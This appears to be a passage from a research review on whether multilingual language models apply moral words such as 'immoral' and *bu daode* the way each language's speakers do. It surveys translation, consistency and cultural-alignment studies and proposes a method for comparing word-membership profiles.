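Some translations had adjectives in the wrong grammatical case. Others were coarser than the original, as when "sleeping with her" became a vulgar expression. Dialect, especially African American English, was hardest to translate. Such errors are tolerable for classification but not for translating an accusation, because a coarser word makes the accusation sound harsher.

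Skórski attributes the gap for authority to differences in how Polish speakers express it. The data can't support this, because the posts and labels all came from the English datasets. The data show that the cues the annotators relied on are still present in Polish, but not whether Polish readers would apply the same labels. Skórski proposes having native speakers relabel a sample to find out.

Cheng and Hale (2025), in *Beyond English*, took Chinese texts that Chinese speakers had labelled, translated them into English with Google Translate, and applied existing English classifiers. They also trained Llama 3.1 further on labelled English texts and their Chinese translations, then had it classify the original Chinese texts. The table gives the results for sentences from Chinese news websites. The scores measure both how well a classifier finds the right cases and how well it avoids false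 alarms, and 1 is perfect.

| Foundation | Guessing | Best English classifier, on translations | Llama 3.1, on the Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Fairness | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Loyalty | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Authority | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Sanctity | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Weighted average | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

On loyalty, the English classifier did worse than guessing. Llama did better throughout, although it gave a moral label to only 72% of the sentences. News was also unusually hard to classify. The same English classifier averaged 0.69 on translations of short scenarios that Chinese speakers had written to illustrate the foundations.

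Cheng and Hale read 100 of the mistakes. Some came from the translation, which lost the meaning of political euphemisms and translated word for word an idiom for staging an accident to get compensation. Llama interpreted idioms more accurately but labelled some cases differently from the Chinese annotators. The annotators tended to label duties towards elderly parents as authority, while Llama often labelled them only as care. The annotators also tended to label cases involving the government as loyalty, while Llama labelled them as authority or fairness.

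A better translator could fix the idioms, but it wouldn't help with the sentences about elderly parents, because a sentence about looking after one's father can be clear in English and still belong to a different category for Chinese readers. A mapping should record this difference in extension, not correct it. However, the Chinese labels don't purely reflect local usage, because annotators first sorted the news sentences by official "core socialist values" before five Chinese speakers relabelled them with the foundations.

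The two studies are compatible. Skórski kept the English labels and trained new classifiers in Polish, which tests whether moral cues survive translation. Cheng and Hale used Chinese speakers' labels with English classifiers, which also tests whether the two groups classify cases the same way.

### What a shared direction could mean

A model might have similar English and Chinese directions because the two communities share a concept and use it similarly in their writing. It might also have learned from many translated documents, which pair "immoral" with *bu daode* whether or not speakers use the words in the same way. Or it might have learned the concept mainly from English and now apply it to every language.

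The one-way transfer in Llama 2 fits the last explanation, but the two-way transfer in BLOOMZ fits it less well. The explanation also fits the finding in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) that changing the language alters models' judgments without making the underlying moral abstractions equally language-specific. Similar directions are not inevitable, since Cheng and Hale cite earlier work in which multilingual models of an older type had distinct moral directions in different languages.

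Testing these explanations requires cases where communities are known to differ, such as how they use *bu daode* and "immoral". Beijing students called spitting *bu daode* more often than killing, while Canadian and Australian students called killing "immoral" more often than spitting. But even the Beijing students who didn't call killing *bu daode* said it was wrong. A model that represents both communities accurately should therefore have similar directions for "wrong" in Chinese and English, but different ones for *bu daode* and "immoral".

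A test could go as follows:

1. People in Beijing and in Canada describe acts in their own words. They sort them as *bu daode* or "immoral", as wrong in some other way, or as not wrong. The researchers set aside spitting, killing and other disputed acts.
2. In each language, the researchers find one direction that separates wrong acts from acceptable ones, and another that separates *bu daode* or "immoral" acts from other wrongs.
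3. They compare the directions from two halves of each community's examples, to see how much similarity to expect within one language.
4. They score the disputed acts along each direction, then steer the model to see whether its answers about those acts change.
5. They repeat all this with models trained on different text. One has seen as few translated documents as possible, and another has learned from much more Chinese than English.

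The explanations predict different results:

| Source of the similarity | Directions for "wrong", with few translated documents | *Bu daode*, when English dominates | *Bu daode*, when Chinese dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared concept of wrongness | still similar | spitting ranks above killing | spitting ranks above killing |
| Translated documents | less similar | either order | either order |
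| An English concept applied to Chinese | may stay similar | killing ranks above spitting | spitting ranks above killing |

More than one explanation may be true, in which case the results would fall in between. Training new models is also expensive, but small ones might be enough to start with. In the smallest OLMo model, the moral directions acquired their common part within the first 5,000 training steps.

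In the steering step, the researchers should also vary the language of the question separately from the language in which the model reasons. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that most comparisons between languages don't separate the two. A model asked in Chinese about spitting might give an English verdict only because it reasons in English.

The test would also need new disputed acts, because a model may have learned the published percentages from its training text. The Chinese examples should come from one community at a time. Hong Kong students applied *bu daode* to killing more often than to spitting, so mixing their examples with examples from Beijing could cancel out the difference the test depends on.

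## Do language models' moral judgments change with the language, and do they match its speakers?

Suppose a language model gives different verdicts in Hindi and English on whether a son may refuse to support his parents. The difference might reflect the views of Hindi speakers. But the model might also be stricter in Hindi even though Hindi speakers are more lenient than English speakers, or it might process Hindi less accurately. Researchers therefore have to test both whether answers vary with the language and whether the variation matches its speakers' views.

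### How much do answers vary with the language?

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, describe two extremes. A model could behave like a polyglot, who holds the same opinions in every language, or like a multitude of people who each speak only one. They asked more than thirty models multiple-choice questions about values in eight European languages, using human translations. They also varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers.

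All the models agreed on some questions, whatever the language, but split on others. Larger, instruction-tuned models were more consistent overall. Even these seemed to answer differently in different languages, but only on certain questions, so an average over the whole questionnaire would be a poor guide to any single question.

The latest version of *One Model, Many Morals* reports larger differences. It tests 13 models that anyone can download on moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and scores how well their verdicts match people's, where 1 is a perfect match. Two of the four sets of dilemmas were originally in English and one in Chinese, with machine translations into the other languages. On the English sets, the models did best in English. On the Chinese set, they did best in Russian (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

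The reasons varied less across languages than the verdicts did. The researchers had one model, Qwen-3.5-27B, explain its answers, and used another model to sort the explanations by ethical theory. In five of the six languages, the explanations relied mostly on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In Hindi, duty was the most common theme. However, a model's explanation may not show how it reached its verdict. Also, only one human expert checked the sorting, by reading 40 explanations in English and Hindi.

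A model can also read a story in one language and reason about it in another. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* tests which language affects the model's judgment more. In one of its dilemmas, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. Across nine models and 847 dilemmas from Reddit, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of condemnations by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the story.

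Most models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese. But the considerations that affected their verdicts, such as harm or loyalty, kept nearly the same order of importance in every condition, with an average rank correlation of 0.88.

A user who switches to another company's model may see a bigger change in moral judgments than one who switches from German to Japanese. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight recent models about up to 105 short stories in six languages and gave each story a score from 0 to 1. Scores for the same story differed by 0.10 on average when one model answered in two languages, and by 0.15 when two models answered in the same language.

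All these experiments use test questions. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* instead looked at 309,815 real conversations in which users had given the company's model, Claude, a task with no single right answer. The sample drew equally on 20 languages and three versions of Claude. For each conversation, a program used Claude to mark which of 339 values its response expressed. The researchers then looked for values that tended to occur together and reduced them to four axes:

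| Axis | Languages nearest each end |
|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic (deference), English (caution) |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi and Arabic (warmth), English and Russian (rigour) |
| Depth or brevity | English (depth), Arabic (brevity) |
| Candour or execution | Dutch (candour), Indonesian (execution) |

People might bring different problems to Claude in Hindi than in Russian, so the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, and the differences remained. This suggests that someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan may come away more encouraged in Hindi than in Russian.

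The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. Claude also assigned all the labels, including those for the controls, so if it labels responses as warm more readily in Arabic than in English, the results would look the same as if its responses were warmer in Arabic. Most of these values concern how Claude talks to people, and a model could be warm in one language and blunt in another while condemning the same acts in both.

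### Do the differences follow the speakers?

UniMoral, the fourth set of dilemmas in *One Model, Many Morals*, includes people's judgments in each of the six languages, so it can be used to check whether models match speakers' views. The scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. A model that adopted the views of each group of speakers should score about equally well in all six languages.

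The people who judged the dilemmas also filled in a questionnaire about their values, such as care and loyalty. If the models' judgments matched the speakers', these values should help predict the models' choices. None of the values was a statistically significant predictor in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi, and care was not significant in any language.

*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) makes a broader comparison with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Both surveys ask people to rate how justifiable various actions are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers put 13 of these questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI has since superseded, in the languages interviewers had used in each country. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

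The model's answers varied by language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The pattern elsewhere depended on the subject:

| Subject | The model's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Tax cheating, bribes, unpaid fares, false benefit claims | Stricter, and nearly the same for every country |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to the range of WEIRD countries, wherever people speak the language |
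| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people outside the WEIRD countries |
| Political violence | More accepting, with larger differences between countries |

The paper is inconsistent about the second row. People in WEIRD countries are more accepting of these things, so answers near their range should be too permissive for most other countries, yet one passage describes the model as more restrictive there. The clearer result is that the model's answers varied much less than people's on these subjects. They varied more on political violence, so the model did not give one set of opinions in every language.

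Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people and models for the moral of a story rather than a judgment of an action. Readers can draw different morals from the same events. In Aesop's fable, an ant that has worked all summer refuses to feed a grasshopper that hasn't, and the moral could be that hard work pays off or that those who have plenty should share. Wu and Piper took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and translated each summary into the main languages of the other 13 countries. Three people then wrote a moral for each story in each language, giving 588 morals in all.

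The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 wrote for stories were at least as similar to the ones people wrote as people's were to each other. But the models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages. The models also favoured common values such as security and benevolence over rarer ones such as power and pleasure.

Wu and Piper conclude that the models show too little cultural variation, but their figures for people make this hard to establish. Two people's morals for the same story had an average similarity of 0.42 if they wrote in different languages, and only 0.011 more if they wrote in the same one. Nearly all the human variety therefore came from differences between individuals. A single model's answers may be similar across languages for the same reason one person's would be, and 14 answers from one Portuguese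 speaker might look just as uniform. A fairer test would compare how much sharing a language increases the similarity of answers, for people and for models.

Readers' preferences don't settle whether a model's morals match a community's either. When people from the same 14 groups chose between two morals for a story, they slightly preferred those from their own culture but consistently preferred GPT-4o's to any written by people. Readers can prefer a polished moral that nobody objects to even if it doesn't resemble what anyone in their community would say.

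### Whose views count as the community's?

People's own values may differ from what they think their neighbours value. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* presents Re³Culture, a dataset that records the two separately. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore answered each question twice, once for themselves and once for what they believed their community expects.

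The researchers also had models play members of these communities. In nearly every case, the simulated answers were closer to what members thought their community valued than to what the members themselves valued. This may be because the text models learn from describes a community's best-known norms more often than its members' private opinions. The simulated answers also varied less than real people's and resembled those of adults under 45 more than those of older adults.

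Whether a model "matches" Japanese speakers depends on whether it is compared with the norms they perceive or with their own opinions. A model could describe Japanese norms just as most Japanese people would and still give advice that few of them would follow in their own lives. Surveys such as those Vicario and colleagues used ask for people's own opinions, so a model that reproduces perceived norms would score badly on them.

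Both kinds of answer are useful for a moral word, because a speaker's own use shows how they apply it, and their guess about other people's use shows what they expect others to understand by it. If everyone in a village privately thinks a small lie to a guest is not shameful, but believes the neighbours think it is, calling such a lie "shameful" will still work as a reproach.

### Other reasons why answers differ

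Translation is the most obvious source of error, and some of the studies checked for it. Wu and Piper found that people agreed about a story's moral to the same degree whether they read the original or a translation. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* repeated its experiment with Google Translate in place of a language model, and the language of the reasoning again had about twice the effect of the language of the story.

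These checks cover the stories, but the question also contains a moral word, and even the best dictionary equivalent can change the question's meaning. A model might judge a killing immoral in English but not *bu daode* in Chinese. A consistency test would count this as an error, although many Beijing students use the words that way. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by writing their questions separately in each language and using several pairs of evaluative words, such as "wrong" and "right" or "oppose" and "support". The choice of words affected the scores even within one language. When the same model judged the same stories with a different pair, the median correlation between its two sets of scores was 0.82.

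Models are also less capable in some languages than in others. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked five small and medium-sized models in six languages for advice on 20 everyday matters, such as health and business, and used another model to grade the answers. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To test whether the grader was biased against Hindi, they translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still got higher marks.

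The content of the answers changed too. None of the questions mentioned a culture, and the researchers translated every answer into English before asking the grading model which culture it reflected. For most answers, the grader chose the culture associated with the original language. This shows that language affects which customs and circumstances a model assumes, but an answer can mention Indian festivals and still give advice few Indians would agree with.

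Together, these results make the low UniMoral score in Hindi ambiguous. The models may have understood the dilemmas but disagreed with Hindi speakers, or they may have misunderstood the dilemmas. Researchers could test this by asking each model a few factual questions about each dilemma, such as who made the promise and who broke it, and scoring only the dilemmas it understood.

Language is also a poor stand-in for community. Interviewers used only Spanish in twelve of the countries that Vicario and colleagues studied, and only Arabic in seven. The researchers calculated one model score for each question in each language, so all twelve Spanish-speaking countries received the same scores, whatever their people thought. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) reduces the problem by choosing languages spoken mainly in one country, such as Indonesian and Burmese. That still leaves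 differences within a country. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, groups within one culture, such as age groups, differed from one another almost as much as whole cultures did (0.31 compared with 0.35 on a questionnaire about ten basic values).

Finally, the form of the answer can change the verdict. When Huang and colleagues let models reply in their own words, about 15% of the replies took both sides, added conditions or gave no opinion. When the models had to choose a letter that stood for a verdict, almost all chose one. A forced choice hides cases where a model would have answered "it depends", and these may be more common in some languages than in others.

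Even "yes" and "no" are unreliable. If a questioner asks "Do you not agree?", a Japanese speaker who disagrees can answer *hai* ("yes"), meaning "that's right, I don't". The model's opening "yes" or "no" conflicted with the rest of its sentence in 3% of replies to plain questions and 31% of replies to negative ones. The models also tended to say "no" whatever the question. As a result, the share of replies that judged an act wrong was about 22 percentage points lower for "Was it wrong?" than for "Was it right?". This tendency varied with the model and the language, so a researcher who asked only one of these two questions could mistake it for a moral difference between, say, German and Korean.

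### From judgments to concepts

None of these studies was designed to find out what a moral word means to a model, and a difference in judgment is weak evidence of a difference in concept. Two people who disagree about whether divorce can be justified usually share the concept of justification. The surveys that Vicario and colleagues used were meant to reveal such disagreements.

Agreement is no better as evidence, since people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In Re³Culture, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared mainly about whether information is accurate and can be checked, and the second about public safety and social order.

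The results about strictness bear more directly on concepts. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* found that models condemned fewer people in Chinese but gave much the same weight to harm, loyalty and other considerations. This fits a model that has one concept of blameworthy conduct and a different threshold for applying it in each language better than one that learned from Chinese texts that different kinds of act deserve blame. However, models also rated how far each story involved each consideration, and the analysis covered only seven broad ones. Two words could have the same relation to all seven and still apply to different acts.

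Most of the questions were also about verdicts that any community can express, such as whether someone acted wrongly. Chinese and English speakers who use *bu daode* and "immoral" for different acts may still agree about which acts are wrong, so a model could match both groups on every verdict and still misuse both words.

### Comparing four membership profiles

A more direct test would examine the words themselves. Researchers would choose a word in one language and its usual translation in another. Using the same list of acts, they would collect one membership profile for each word from its speakers and another from the model, for a total of four.

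The invented words *tolva* and *brenn* can illustrate the comparison. The table repeats the speakers' figures from the earlier example and adds figures for two imaginary models, P and Q, which give the same answers about *tolva* but different answers about *brenn*.

| Act | *Tolva*, speakers | *Brenn*, speakers | *Tolva*, P and Q | *Brenn*, P | *Brenn*, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
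| Stealing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Spitting in the street | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rudeness to a parent | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The same measure of overlap as before gives these results:

| Profiles compared | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| The model's *tolva* and the model's *brenn* | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| The model's *tolva* and the speakers' *tolva* | 0.95 | 0.95 |
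| The model's *brenn* and the speakers' *brenn* | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| The model's *brenn* and the speakers' *tolva* | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Among the speakers, the overlap between *tolva* and *brenn* is 0.54, so both models treat the words as more alike than people do. Both models' use of *brenn* is also closer to community A's use of *tolva* than to community B's use of *brenn*, as one would expect from a model that had learned the concept from A and attached B's word to it.

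Q's answers change more between the languages than P's (an overlap of 0.78 compared with 0.85), but they change in the wrong place. Q differs only on stealing, about which the two communities agree. To measure how far a model follows the speakers, researchers can compare its change for each act with theirs:

share followed = Σ (m′ᵢ − mᵢ)(h′ᵢ − hᵢ) / Σ (h′ᵢ − hᵢ)²

Here hᵢ and h′ᵢ are the speakers' figures for act i with *tolva* and *brenn*, and mᵢ and m′ᵢ are the model's. The result is 1 if the model changes exactly as people do, 0 if its changes are unrelated to theirs, and negative if it tends to move in the opposite direction. For P it is 0.24 / 0.94 = 0.26, so P makes about a quarter of the adjustment it should. For Q it is 0. A study that measured only whether answers vary with the language would have rated Q more responsive than P.

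The figures for people are shares of a community. A model isn't a community, so if it gives the same answer every time, its profile will contain only zeros and ones. When the models in Huang and colleagues' study answered freely, their scores were at one end of the scale or the other 81% of the time. The researchers should therefore also ask both the model and the speakers how far the word applies and what share of local people would use it. The model's answers about local people would show what information the model has about the community, and its other answers would show how the model itself uses the word.

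The studies described above suggest several precautions:

- **Cases.** People from both communities describe the acts in their own words, and native speakers check the translations. The model answers factual questions about each act, and the researchers report separately on those it misunderstood.
- **Questions.** Each question appears in two versions, one with the word and one with its opposite. The model answers in a full sentence and may say "partly", "it depends" or "the question doesn't arise".
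- **Speakers.** Participants come from one named community, such as students in Beijing, and not from everyone who speaks the language. The researchers also compare two random halves of each group, as a baseline.
- **A control pair.** The test includes two words that bilingual speakers consider close equivalents. If the model's profiles differ as much for these as for *tolva* and *brenn*, the cause is probably the language and not the concept.

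The researchers can also separate the word from the language by asking, in A's language, whether each act is *brenn*. If P's answers then came close to those of community B, P would have learned how B uses *brenn* but failed to apply this when speaking B's language. If the answers stayed close to those for *tolva*, P would probably not have learned the difference between the two words.

Researchers should check the words' normative roles separately. After the model has called an act *brenn*, they should ask it what may follow, for instance whether the neighbours can demand an apology, and ask the speakers the same question.
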